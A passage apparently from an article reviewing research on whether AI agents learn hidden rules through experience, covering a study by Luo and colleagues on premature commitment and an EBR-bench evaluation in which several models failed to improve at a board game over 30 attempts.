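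Luo and colleagues also argue that agents become locked into their early assumptions, citing the model's growing certainty about its next word as a run went on. But an agent that has worked out the rules should also become more certain, so growing certainty could mean that the agent is either stuck or learning. They also read individual runs and found that agents kept to a narrow set of familiar actions, which is better evidence of premature commitment.

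People scored higher than all five models tested, but those models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra has since scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, another test with hidden rules, so these results are probably weak evidence of how the best current agents would do.

A newer test suggests that some of the weakness lasted into 2026. In July, Epoch AI released EBR-bench, in which models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly, and found little evidence that they learn from experience. Kirgis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hadn't improved after 30 attempts, even though all three could write down what they had learned. The models had their notes throughout, so a harness that loses information can't be the whole explanation.
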